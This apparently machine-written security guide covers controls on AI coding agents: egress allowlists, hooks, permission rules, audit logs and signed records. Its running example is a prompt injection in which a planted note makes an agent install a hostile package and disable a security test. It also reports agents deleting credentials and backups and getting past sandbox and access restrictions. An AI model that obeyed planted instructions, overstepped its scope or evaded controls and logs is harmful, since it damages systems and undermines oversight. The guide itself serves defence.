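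The rule has to cover every protocol, meaning every format that programs use to communicate. A web proxy handles web requests, but programs can also use remote login, file transfer, name lookups and other protocols. In September 2026, an agent in a supposedly offline OpenAI training environment reached the internet through a gap in its restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. The safest design blocks all traffic and then opens one route to the proxy, because a design that allows traffic by default and filters only the web leaves open any protocol its designers forgot.

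### Separating agents from production

Segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks traffic between them unless a rule permits it. It limits access to internal systems in the same way that an egress allowlist limits access to the internet. An agent that fixes parser bugs has no reason to contact the production database, so its zone should have no route there. Then, even if the agent finds a production password in an old settings file, it can't use the password to connect to the database directly.

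*Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a design in which the agents' zone blocks inbound and outbound traffic by default. Agents can reach the name-lookup service, a gateway and a short list of outside hosts, usually just the model service. They cannot reach the interface that controls the Kubernetes cluster. When an agent needs to change something in the cluster, it sends a request to a tool server behind the gateway. The tool server holds the credentials and can reject the request.

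Companies can often limit an agent's network access with equipment they already own. Gartner analyst Meghan Hollis says in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that ordinary segmentation and firewall rules can isolate an agent from production and the internet, though teams should check for open ports that lead out. Aaron Beardslee at the security company Securonix lets his agents communicate only with a specific target on specific ports.

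Segmentation works poorly for an agent that runs directly on an employee's laptop. The company network usually treats the laptop as one device, so a rule that blocks the agent from a system also blocks the employee. If the agent runs in a virtual machine with its own network address, the network can apply separate rules to it.

Some organisations remove live internet access altogether. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it trains its most advanced models this way, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The models practise searching and browsing on stored web pages. A company could do something similar on a smaller scale by keeping local copies of the documentation its agents use most.

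### Gateways for model traffic

Every agent has to contact a model, so even the strictest allowlist contains at least one entry for that purpose. A model gateway is a company-run server that receives agents' model requests and forwards them to the provider. The firewall then blocks direct connections to model providers, which also helps a team notice unapproved agents.

The gateway can restrict which models and providers staff use, set spending limits and record requests. It also acts as a credential broker for the provider's key. The relay that Houlamy and colleagues built for grading coding agents works this way and by default forwards only requests to run the model.

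That restriction matters because many providers also store files at the same address as their models. If an agent could reach the provider directly with a key that an attacker supplied, it could upload company data to the attacker's account without contacting an unlisted domain. A gateway that accepts only model requests and always uses the company's key prevents this.

Providers also run some tools, such as web search, on their own machines. Houlamy and colleagues point out that this traffic leaves from the provider's network, where the company's allowlist has no effect. In the parser example, an agent whose commands run without network access could still read a hostile page through the provider's search tool, or put confidential text into a search query. The company has to switch off such tools, at the gateway or in the provider's settings, when the task doesn't need them.

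A gateway handles every prompt, including any source code or customer data in it, so its logs need the same protection as the systems that data came from. If every agent depends on one gateway, a fault in it stops them all.

### Is the network the natural place to enforce limits?

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) begins its argument with the weakness of advisory controls, which fail when an attacker manipulates the model supposed to follow them.

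Tran and colleagues write that network engineers have spent decades securing communication between machines that don't trust each other. They cite Ethane, a 2007 system in which a central controller set the policy for a whole network and simple switches enforced it. Ethane's designers found that such a policy works only if all traffic passes through an enforcement point. Tran and colleagues want the same for agents, with every destination blocked by default and each task given a revocable permission to send specific data to a specific recipient.

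Tran and colleagues argue that an agent's leaks should be stopped outside the agent, though the end-to-end argument, a well-known principle of internet design, seems to suggest otherwise. The principle holds that a function belongs at the endpoints of a network, rather than inside it, when only the endpoints can perform it completely. They reply that a manipulated agent is an endpoint that can't reliably stop its own leaks.

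They accept that fixed rules are too crude on their own. Medical details may be appropriate in a message to a health service but not in one to a restaurant-booking service, even if the agent is allowed to contact both. Their design therefore pairs each agent with a sidecar, a separate program that intercepts its actions. The sidecar applies fixed rules to clear cases and sends the rest to a second engine, which assesses them based on the task, the data and the recipient. The paper proposes the design but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how many leaks the design would stop or how much legitimate work it would block.

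The case for network limits is strongest for data leaving the company and weakest for actions that never cross a network. Joos and Pradel tested a malicious tool that checks a code change as advertised but also deletes a system file holding group passwords. The deletion happens entirely on the machine, so no network rule can prevent it. Their system stops it by checking requests to the operating system before they run.

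Tran and colleagues partly anticipate this, because their sidecar also covers file access and the agent's memory, but then it is no longer a network control. A program between the agent and the network can't block a file deletion unless something in the operating system passes the request to it first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about agent gateways, which can enforce policy only on the calls they observe, not on what code does inside a sandbox. Tran and colleagues make a good case for enforcing policy outside the agent, but the network is only one place to do it.

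The other difficulty is that the second engine can't judge whether a message suits the task without knowing what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far. Much of that information comes from the agent, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate it. Results from Joos and Pradel suggest that this is a real concern. Their reviewing model also reads the user's task, and attacks that planted text there succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 7% for other attacks, although most of the successes involved actions that were not clearly harmful.

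A company that adopts this kind of review should therefore let it block more requests than the allowlist does, but never allow one that the allowlist blocks. The review should also get the user's request directly from the harness, which received it before the agent read anything hostile.

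## Hooks, permission rules and managed settings in the harness

Before an action runs, the harness has the developer's request, the conversation so far and the exact action the model proposes. A network proxy can refuse a download, but it may have no information about why the agent requested it. Administrators can add their own checks to the harness before the action runs. The most flexible kind is a hook, a program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each tool call.

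### One tool call through a hook

Suppose the agent fixing the parser bug has read the planted setup note and tries to install `format-fixtures`, the package the note recommends. Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude Code handles such a call when an administrator has set up a hook for shell commands.

1. The model proposes a call to the shell tool, which Claude Code names `Bash`, with the command `npm install format-fixtures`.
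2. Claude Code finds a hook registered for `PreToolUse`, the moment before a tool runs, and starts the hook's program.
3. It passes the program the tool's name and arguments as JSON, a structured text format.
4. The program looks for the package on the company's list of reviewed packages and prints a decision.
5. Claude Code applies the decision. On `allow` it skips the prompt to the developer, on `deny` it refuses the call and gives the model the reason, and on `ask` it puts the question to the developer.

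The program's input includes these fields:

```json
{
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "cwd": "/work/parser",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": { "command": "npm install format-fixtures" }
}
```

The package is not on the list, so the program prints:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "Package is not on the reviewed list."
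  }
}
```

Because the model receives the reason, it can look for a reviewed package or tell the developer that it is stuck. A deny rule elsewhere in the settings still applies when a hook returns `allow`, so a mistake in a hook can't cancel it.

Guarding against the note's other instruction, to switch off the security test, needs a second hook, which could cover Claude Code's editing tools and return `ask` for any file in the folder of security tests. But the agent could also change the file with a shell command or a script it has just written, and the hook on the editing tools would not run, so the repository's lock on the test is still essential.

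A hook also checks only the text of a command, and a script that the command runs can change between the check and the run. Rashidi's survey includes a study of such stale checks across 66 agent tasks, in which combining three defences reduced them from 12% of runs to 8%.

Some hooks run after the agent has acted, too late to prevent the action. AWS recommends running scripts, such as security scanners, when a file is saved, and asking a model at the end of a task whether the agent changed files outside its scope. Both can catch a password left in the code before it goes any further, but neither would stop a package from running hostile code during installation.

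### When a hook crashes or hangs

In Claude Code, a hook program can also refuse a call by returning exit code 2 when it finishes. Claude Code has treated most other error codes as faults in the hook, so it reports the error and continues with the call. If the hook runs past its time limit, Claude Code cancels the hook and continues with the call. Engineers call this failing open, as opposed to failing closed, where a fault leads to a refusal.

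A company that relies on the package hook could therefore lose its protection without noticing. If the server with the list of reviewed packages goes down, the hook program crashes or hangs, and the install command runs as if there were no hook.

The program can guard against this by catching its own errors and returning `deny`, and by giving up on a slow lookup before the harness's time limit expires. It can't catch a fault that stops it from starting, such as a missing file, so the team needs a second check for that case. If no rule approves `npm install` in advance, the ordinary permission check still applies when the hook fails, and the harness prompts the developer or, in auto mode, uses the classifier.

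Codex's automatic reviewer, a model that decides on approval requests, fails closed. According to OpenAI, the action does not run if the review fails, times out or returns unreadable output.

Harnesses change often, so a team should test this behaviour rather than trust a description of it. Three tests cover most of it: a hook that exits with an error, a hook that sleeps past its time limit, and a setting that points to a missing program. The team checks whether the tool call ran in each case and repeats the tests after an upgrade.

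### Permission rules

A permission rule is simpler than a hook. It pairs a pattern with a decision and runs no program of its own, so less can break.

Codex's command rules compare the beginning of a command with a list of words. OpenAI has published two of the rules it uses for its own staff. One lets Codex view and list pull requests, and the other lets it inspect Kubernetes resources while debugging. A team could write rules in the same format for the parser project:

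```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["npm", ["install", "add"]],
    decision = "prompt",
    justification = "New packages must be on the reviewed list.",
)
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", "merge"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "A person merges changes.",
)
```

The inner list holds alternatives, so the first rule requires approval for both `npm install` and `npm add`. The second blocks merging pull requests with GitHub's command-line tool.

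The first rule doesn't match `npm i`, a short form of the same command. Rashidi's survey reports that command denylists, which name forbidden commands and permit the rest, often fail in practice. It is safer to allow the commands a task needs and require approval for everything else. Denials are still useful for catching honest mistakes, provided another control backs them up.

An allow rule needs as much thought as a deny rule. OpenAI's second rule permits `kubectl get`, a read-only command that can read whatever the engineer's credential can reach, which may include passwords stored in the cluster. The rule is reasonable for staff whose credentials can't read those passwords. If another company copied it for developers with wide production access, the agent could run the command outside the sandbox, without asking anyone, and print passwords into its context.

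### Connectors, single actions and gateways

Agents also act through connectors, most of which are MCP servers. An administrator can limit a whole connector, a single action within it, or each call as it passes through a gateway.

A connector allowlist names the servers that the harness may use. In Claude Cowork, according to Clinton, an administrator first enables a connector for the organisation or for certain roles, and each employee then authorises it for their own account. He points out that choosing the connectors also determines which data the agent can reach. AWS treats the file that lists the servers as the control point and wants teams to review it as they would an access policy. It also warns against the setting `autoApprove: ["*"]` in Kiro, its coding tool, which removes the approval prompt from every call to a server.

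One reason to keep the allowlist short is that some MCP servers are unsafe. The largest study of them in Rashidi's survey examined 1,899 open-source servers and found conventional vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's own description) in 5.5%. Another study tested seven well-known MCP clients and found that most did not check descriptions for such instructions. A client that reviews a description only once can also miss later malicious changes, so an allowlist entry should record the version that someone reviewed.

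Administrators can remove individual actions from an approved connector. In Clinton's example, a security team that most fears losing the production database takes the "delete" action out of the agent's tool list, so the agent can't call it. This is sturdier than a rule that depends on matching wording.

But it covers only that connector. Clinton warns that an agent with access to an engineer's browser or command line could delete the same database from there. The team should also give the connector a credential without delete permission, as a second safeguard that doesn't depend on the harness.

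Codex always requires approval for a tool that its server labels as destructive, even if the server also labels it read-only. But a poorly written or malicious server can omit the label, which is another reason to review servers before allowing them.

An MCP gateway is a company-run server that receives tool calls and forwards the permitted ones. It applies the same policy to every harness and keeps working if an employee changes the settings on a laptop. The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 favors a similar approach, calling for "centralized policy decision points for each action", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. A gateway usually receives the arguments of a call but not the conversation that led to it, so it can more easily refuse a payment over a limit than one unrelated to the task.

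| Control | What it decides on | In the parser example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | Anything a program can look up about a proposed call | Refuses the unreviewed package | What a permitted command goes on to do; faults, if the hook fails open |
| Permission rule | The wording of a command or the name of a tool | Sends `npm install` for approval | Other wordings of the same command |
| Connector allowlist | Which servers the harness may use | Keeps out an unreviewed connector | What an approved server does |
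| Removed action | What a connector offers | Leaves no "merge" action to call | The same effect through a shell or browser |
| MCP gateway | The tool, its arguments and the caller | Refuses a merge from any harness | Shell commands and servers that run on the laptop |
| Repository protection | The submitted change | Blocks the merge while the test is disabled | Everything that happened on the laptop |

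Only the last row covers every route to a merge. AWS recommends that the build system scan each change for exposed passwords first, because that check takes the fewest resources, and then for flaws in the code, its dependencies and its infrastructure settings. A critical finding stops the build. AWS suggests that these failures block changes on the main branch but only produce warnings on working branches, so that an agent can submit unfinished work but not release it.

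### Managed settings

Most controls in the harness are lines in a configuration file. On a laptop, **the agent can edit any file the developer can**, unless a sandbox prevents it. A planted instruction could lead the agent to delete the package hook before installing the package. A developer in a hurry could do the same.

Managed settings are harness configuration that administrators set and users cannot override. OpenAI divides its Codex configuration accordingly. Ordinary settings go in `config.toml`, and the limits go in `requirements.toml`. Two lines from its published requirements are:

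```toml
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
allowed_web_search_modes = ["cached"]
```

The first line disallows `danger-full-access` and therefore the `--yolo` flag, which turns off both the sandbox and the approval prompts. The second line limits web searches to OpenAI's stored index. Administrators can also use `allowed_approvals_reviewers` to decide whether staff may hand approvals to the automatic reviewer.

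OpenAI delivers its requirements in three ways: from the cloud, through the management system for Macs, and as local files. The same requirements apply in the desktop app, the command-line tool and the code editor extension, and OpenAI varies them by team to test changes. The choice of route matters for other companies because a developer with administrator rights can edit a local file. Cloud requirements avoid that problem, but a developer who signs in with a personal account may not receive them, so the company should test that case.

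A developer who copies OpenAI's ordinary settings also lets Codex write to `~/development`. If all their projects are in that folder, an agent sent to fix a parser in one of them can change the others too. Allowing a narrower folder reduces this risk, but the agent will occasionally have to request approval.

Claude Code has a managed setting, `allowManagedHooksOnly`, that makes the harness ignore hooks defined by users and projects. This matters because a hook is code, and a repository can include hooks in its settings files. The setting also blocks developers' harmless hooks, such as one that formats a file after each edit.

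The hook program, the list of reviewed packages and anything else the program reads need the same protection as the settings file. If the locked settings file points to a script in the developer's home folder, the agent can rewrite the script and get around the lock.

### Approval by people and by models

Some actions are too risky to allow in advance and too useful to forbid. For these the harness stops and asks.

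Codex prompts the developer when an action would cross the sandbox boundary or when a rule requires approval. The developer can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Session-wide approval saves time but creates a risk of what Rashidi calls lingering authority, a permission that outlives the subtask it was for. For example, the developer might approve package installations for the session so that the parser agent can install a legitimate test tool. If the agent then reads the planted note, the earlier approval also covers the hostile package. PORTICO, a research system in Rashidi's survey, withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask ends.

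Administrators can also choose which approval prompts developers see. Codex's granular policy can keep prompts for sandbox crossings while automatically rejecting others, such as requests for extra permissions. A developer can turn off all prompts with `--ask-for-approval never`. This is less risky than it sounds inside a sandbox, because Codex still has to work within the sandbox's limits. Repeated prompts tire people, which is one reason vendors now offer models to answer them.

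In Codex the feature is called auto-review. The harness sends the planned action and the recent context to a second agent, which checks for data leaving the company, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions. According to OpenAI, the risk rating then determines the outcome.

| Risk rating | Result |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | Can proceed if the policy allows it |
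| High | Needs enough authorisation from the user, and no deny rule may match |
| Critical | Refused |

When a team turns on auto-review, the reviewer, a second model, checks only the actions that would have needed approval anyway. In the parser example, installing the package from the public registry requires network access, so the request goes to the reviewer. Disabling the test is the more insidious half of the attack, but it is an edit inside the workspace, so it doesn't go to the reviewer.

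If the reviewer refuses an action, the harness won't run it. But a reviewer model that has read the planted note in the recent context may accept that the package is necessary and let the action cross the boundary. The company therefore can't guarantee that the boundary will stop any action the reviewer might approve. If a network rule that no approval can override also blocks the public registry, a mistaken approval has no effect. Without such a rule, the reviewer is an advisory control, however well it performs on average.

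Agent-Sentry, a research system in Rashidi's survey, compares an agent's actions with past runs, applies fixed checks to sensitive values and asks a model about ambiguous cases. In two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let through 95.1% of legitimate runs. At those rates, a company with 1,000 legitimate runs a day would get about 49 false alarms, and about one in 18 of those injections would still succeed. Another research system in the survey, the Open Agent Passport, applies fixed policy before each tool call. Attackers succeeded in 74.6% of attempts without it and in none under its strictest policy. Whoever writes that policy has to anticipate what the agent may legitimately do, and the result holds only if nobody has compromised the software enforcing it.

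### Actions nobody asked for

Fixed policy has the most trouble with actions that the agent is allowed to take but the user never wanted. Rashidi's survey gives a rate of up to 17.1% for such actions, citing an experiment in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The survey calls the actions benign, but in the study only the tasks were benign, and some of the actions were destructive. The study also reported many other results, the highest well above 17.1%.

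In the study's simplest scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder. The folder holds two project files, two obvious junk files and `.env.old`, the only copy of a set of production credentials. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. Three of the four harnesses tested on this scenario destroyed the credentials.

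The 17.1% comes from an experiment on wording in which Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, 76 tasks in two versions. The versions were identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. The agent overstepped in 13 tasks without the paragraph and in none with it. With Sonnet 4.6, removing the paragraph raised the count from 3 to 12.

Writing down the scope is easy, but its effect shrank in the larger benchmark. There the researchers also varied the style of the request, the files and the distractions, and the same paragraph made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points. AWS's advice to list the behaviour that must not change in the specification for a bug fix is still sensible, but such a list is only guidance to a model. Clinton also expects companies to strip out elaborate prompts as models improve, which would remove any control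 that existed only in a prompt.

The main benchmark had 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. These are the rates of overstepping for the three models that the researchers ran in all four harnesses:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
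| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |

The same model overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, an open-source harness that stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, so overstepping less doesn't seem to have hurt its performance. However, OpenHands's overstepping rates exclude runs that timed out.

A company should discount these rates somewhat before applying them to its own agents. The researchers turned off the harnesses' permission checks, so the rates show what agents attempt when nothing stops them. The researchers also used fixed rules to identify runs in which an agent overstepped. A person who re-examined 50 runs found that the rules had missed no cases, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, all in one common category.

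The ranking of harnesses doesn't hold up well either. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with 10,000 runs that generates its scenarios adaptively, found overstepping in 19.51% of tasks. OpenHands, this time with the model GLM-5, had the highest rate, at 57.20%. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable because they used different scenarios and largely different models, but a team that chose OpenHands because it seemed cautious in the first study would have reason to test it again.

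Permission rules help here only if someone foresaw the particular action, and few people would write a rule about `.env.old`. A team can do better with a rule that limits edits to the files the task involves. For the parser bug, a hook could refuse edits outside the parser's source and test folders, and the sandbox could make everything else read-only. The agent could still make unwanted changes inside those folders, but version control can undo them.

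Backups also need to be stored where the agent can't reach them. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS during a migration. The agent also erased the backup, which was on the same storage volume.

### Australia's guidance, and flaws in the harness itself

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published its first update on harnesses on 13 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It mainly describes what a harness adds to a model, including planning, tool use, checking of outputs and coordination between agents, and gives little advice on how organisations can restrain their own agents. The update lists harnesses that find security flaws, such as Microsoft's MDASH, which directs more than 100 specialised agents. ASD warns that attackers can use the same software, and urges organisations to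 adopt such tools, verify the results and fix the flaws they find.

On 24 July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice on the opportunities and emerging risks of increasingly capable agents. In September it published guidance on the harness. Its announcement, *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, describes the harness as influencing security, governance and operational risk. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* also reports the agency's call for controls in the harness.

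Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already reached a similar conclusion about prompt injection. If that conclusion is right, a team should put more effort into checking actions than filtering text. A filter has to recognise every form a hostile instruction might take, whereas the package hook only checks whether `format-fixtures` is on the list, without reading the planted note.

The harness that runs these checks has flaws of its own. Besides the two in Claude Code, Rashidi confirmed one in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio that let an attacker inject commands. All three have patches. At Pwn2Own Berlin, an entry that exploited a single flaw in how Codex handled its input won $40,000, and two entries broke Cursor. The organisers accepted only attacks that began with ordinary use of the agent, such as opening a repository or a web page, and ruled out any that needed an unsafe mode,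 so careful configuration alone would not necessarily have stopped these attacks.

Administrators should therefore enforce a minimum version of the harness along with its settings. For Claude Code that means at least 2.0.65, which fixed the later of the two flaws Rashidi describes, and in practice a much newer release. A `PreToolUse` hook could not have prevented exploitation of the earlier flaw, in the trust prompt, because the project's code ran before the model had proposed any tool call. When developers open unfamiliar repositories, they should run the harness in a disposable environment that holds no credentials.

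## Recording what agents do and stopping them

When a control fails, the security team has to find out what the agent did and prevent further harm. It can only use records that someone arranged to collect beforehand. An audit trace is a set of linked records showing who asked for what, what the agent did, what the controls allowed and what changed.

### What to record

OpenAI lists the minimum that a record of an agent's work should include: the person or system that started the work, the agent and task, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals and decisions, and the result and its effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* adds the version of the policy that applied and the material the agent had read before it acted.

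For one step of the parser task, in which the agent installs the package that the planted note recommends, the record might look like this:

| Field | Sample value | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:15:03 | Where the action falls in the sequence |
| Person | `developer-4127` | Who delegated the work |
| Agent | `coding-agent`, with its workload identity, harness version and model | Which other agents may have the same fault |
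| Task | `parser-bug-881` | Which request the action belongs to |
| Action number | 42 | Which decision and result belong to this proposal |
| Tool and arguments | `Bash`, `npm install format-fixtures` | What the agent tried to do |
| Destination | Company package registry | Where the request went |
| Earlier inputs | The repository's setup note, read at 10:14 | Where the idea may have come from |
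| Policy decision | Package hook crashed, call continued; policy version 17 | Why nothing stopped it |
| Approval | None | Whether a person agreed |
| Result | Finished without an error | What the tool reported |
| Effect | New package files on the laptop | What changed |

The last two fields often differ. A tool can report success after doing something nobody wanted, and an action that timed out may still have gone through. The record of the effect therefore has to come from the system that changed.

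Refused actions need records too. Without them, a responder can't tell whether a control blocked an attempt or the agent never made one. A run of refusals is also often the first sign of trouble.

The task identifier links the records. The company adds it to the agent's token so that the gateway and the repository can copy it into their logs. The authorisation server or the harness should assign it, because a manipulated model could label its actions with another task's number. Operating system records have no field for a task, so the harness has to log the machine and process number of each command it starts. The team can then match those numbers to the device's records, provided all the systems' clocks are synchronised.

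If one agent asks another for help, the request should include the identifier. Otherwise the work of Anthropic's incident-response agent and the coding agent that wrote its fix would appear in the logs as two unrelated tasks.

### One incident in three logs

Suppose the parser agent runs on a laptop without a sandbox, and the company's registry fetches any public package on request. The laptop's traffic passes through an access gateway, which checks destinations and tokens. Endpoint monitoring software on the laptop records processes and file access. The package contains a hostile installation script.

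| Time | Harness | Endpoint monitoring | Access gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:40 | Agent reads the setup note | Harness opens a file | Nothing |
| 10:15:03 | Agent proposes the installation; the hook crashes and the command runs | Package manager starts | Download from the company registry, allowed |
| 10:15:09 | Nothing | A script opens the developer's cloud keys, then connects to the gateway | Connection to an unknown address, refused |
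| 10:15:12 | Command finishes without an error | Package manager exits | Nothing |
| 10:17:30 | Agent disables the security test | Test file changes | Nothing |
| 10:19:00 | Agent opens a draft pull request | `git` runs | Upload to the repository, allowed |

An investigator who had only the harness log would see nothing wrong with the installation. They would find the disabled test and reject the pull request, but leave the exposed cloud key in use.

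The endpoint log records that a script opened the key file, but it lists everything under the developer's account. The entry for the installation command would look the same if the developer had typed it. The log doesn't record why the package was there. It also omits the script's intended destination, because the script connected through the gateway.

The gateway records the incident as a permitted download, a refused connection and a routine upload. It has no record of the key file, and no record of the disabled test unless it inspects the contents of uploads.

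Together the logs show that a planted note led to a package that read a key and tried, but failed, to send it to a stranger. They don't prove that the key stayed on the laptop, because the script could have hidden a copy in a file that went out with the upload at 10:19. The team should read the uploaded changes and replace the key whatever it finds.

Investigators usually look in the harness log to learn why an agent acted, since it can hold both the user's request and the model's reasoning. When the incident-response agent at Anthropic first asked another agent for a fix, Clinton and colleagues found out why from its recorded reasoning, which no network or device log would have contained. But that reasoning is still the agent's own account, and the co-founder of Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, advises companies to look for evidence in the logs of the systems that receive the agent's requests.

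The same article recommends learning how each agent identity normally behaves in those systems, so that unusual behavior raises an alert. This is especially useful for provider-hosted agents, because the provider holds the detailed record of their steps.

### Sending the records to a SIEM

Harness records are most useful in the SIEM, where analysts can search them alongside other security records. Codex and Claude Cowork both support OpenTelemetry, an open standard for formatting and sending records from software.

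Codex can export user prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of MCP servers, and the network proxy's decisions to allow or deny a connection. OpenAI has published the export settings it uses for its own staff. This version, adapted for another company, sends records to a company server and leaves out the prompts:

```toml
[otel]
environment = "prod"
log_user_prompt = false

[otel.exporter.otlp-http]
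endpoint = "https://telemetry.example.com/v1/logs"
protocol = "binary"
```

OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex turns on prompt logging and sends the records to an address on the same machine, presumably so that a collector program can forward them. A command running with the developer's rights might be able to stop the collector. Employees may also be able to turn off the export, because the sample's settings are in Codex's ordinary configuration file.

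Claude Cowork exports a record of each tool call, including the tool's name, the MCP server, the parameters, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, the user's identity and session details. In July 2026, Clinton wrote that Cowork activity did not appear in Anthropic's Compliance API or formal audit logs. A company relying on those would have had no record of Cowork activity unless it had also set up the export. OpenAI's compliance platform does receive Codex activity for enterprise and education customers. OpenAI's account of its deployment lists no gaps in the Codex export.

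A record of tool calls lacks some of the fields in the table above. It can show that a test command succeeded but not which files the tests opened. The fields Clinton lists for Cowork also omit the policy version and the effect in the target system. A hook can log some of the missing details about each call, but the rest has to come from the device and the target system.

OpenAI uses these records to explain alerts from other tools. When endpoint monitoring reports something unusual, an AI triage agent reads the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and any network refusals. It gives its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the event was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem. OpenAI also uses the records to see which tools its staff use and where the network policy blocks too much.

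A triage agent reads text that an attacker may have written, including the planted note. According to National Law Review, the October guidance from NIST and its partner agencies is that organisations should assume the output they monitor may contain exploits aimed at the monitor. The triage agent should therefore be able to recommend closing an alert but not to close the alert itself.

Good monitoring can greatly shorten an incident. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within an hour. By contrast, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and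 the agency concerned, Services Australia, did not hear about it until 10 September.

### Whether to store prompts

Security teams and privacy officers often disagree about whether to record prompts. A prompt can show who is responsible for an agent's action. If an agent installs software after the developer wrote only "fix the parser bug", the decision to install it came from the agent or an attacker. If the developer had added "and install whatever the setup note asks for", the developer would be partly responsible.

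Running the task again may not show an investigator what happened, either. Participants in a NIST workshop pointed out that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, so an incident can be hard to reproduce.

Employees paste customer records, medical details and passwords into prompts. Copying all of that into a SIEM gives every analyst access to it and creates another copy that attackers could steal. The prompts also contain a good deal of information about the employees.

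OpenAI's sample configuration from May logs prompts, while its August guide advises companies to minimise or redact sensitive content and warns that storing it can create privacy obligations. Cowork's export includes prompt content by default and Claude Code's omits it, though administrators can change either setting. Clinton suggests that companies settle the privacy question before they turn the export on.

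Cowork's exports can still contain private data when prompts are left out, because they include the parameters of each tool call. For an email tool, these may include the message itself. A team has to filter the parameters too, starting with passwords and keys.

A reasonable compromise is to keep two stores with different rules. The periods here are examples:

| | Decision records | Content |
|---|---|---|
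| What it holds | Identifiers, tool, destination, decision, result | Prompts, full arguments, model reasoning |
| Where | SIEM | Separate encrypted store |
| Who can read it | Security analysts | Named responders, with a logged reason |
| How long | One year | 90 days, or longer once an incident opens |

Recent incidents suggest that much shorter periods would be risky. TechRadar reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia, and that Google needed about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. Logs kept for 30 days would have been deleted by then in all three cases, and logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted in the Google case. These incidents happened at AI laboratories during training or evaluation, so an ordinary company's delays may be shorter or longer. If a company has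 measured its own delays, those figures are a better guide.

Each decision record can also contain a fingerprint of the prompt, a short value computed from its text. If someone later produces the prompt, the team can check whether it matches the original. The calculation should include a secret value, because otherwise anyone with the log could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the fingerprint.

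### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

On a laptop, the agent can normally edit the harness's local log, just as it can edit the developer's other files. Someone who plants instructions in a repository can therefore also tell the agent to delete the log. An agent might also clear the log without any hostile instruction while trying to free disk space.

It is safest to send each record off the agent's machine as soon as the harness creates it. The machine's credential for the log store should let it add records but not read, change or delete them, and the people who administer the agents should not also administer the log store.

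Cryptography can then reveal later changes to the records. In a hash chain, each record includes a fingerprint of the record before it. If someone alters record 42, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in record 43. To hide the change, they would have to rebuild every later record, which they can't do convincingly if a separate program signs each one with a key they don't have. A chain doesn't reveal that someone has deleted the newest records, so the team should regularly store the latest fingerprint somewhere else.

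A log that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. If the collector stops at 10:10, the records up to then will pass every check, but the installation at 10:15 will be missing. Regular test messages expose such a gap. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unwanted activity. A company could block only some actions during an outage, for example by letting an agent keep reading files but not install packages or submit code.

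High-assurance audit was rare in the 70 agent projects that Wei examined, so most teams will have to build it themselves or buy it separately.

### Signing records at the exits

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source tool from Cygnux Labs, still in its first version, that runs each job in a microVM with no network card. The agent can exchange data with the outside only through channels that a program on the host controls, and the tool does its recording there. The channels carry commands into the microVM and carry network connections, model calls and finished changes out.

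At each exit, a separate program called the signer applies a policy and signs a record of the decision. The agent can't reach the signer or its key. The records form a hash chain, which the operator can export as one file for anyone to check offline. The host also acts as a credential broker.

In the parser example, the job would go roughly as follows:

1. The operator starts the agent in the microVM, and the signer records that command before it runs.
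2. The agent tries to install `format-fixtures` from the public registry. If the registry isn't on the allowlist and the signer's policy doesn't refuse the request, the host holds it for up to two minutes while it waits for a person to approve it.
3. Nobody does, so the host refuses the connection and records the refusal.
4. The agent disables the security test inside the microVM. Nothing records the edit yet.
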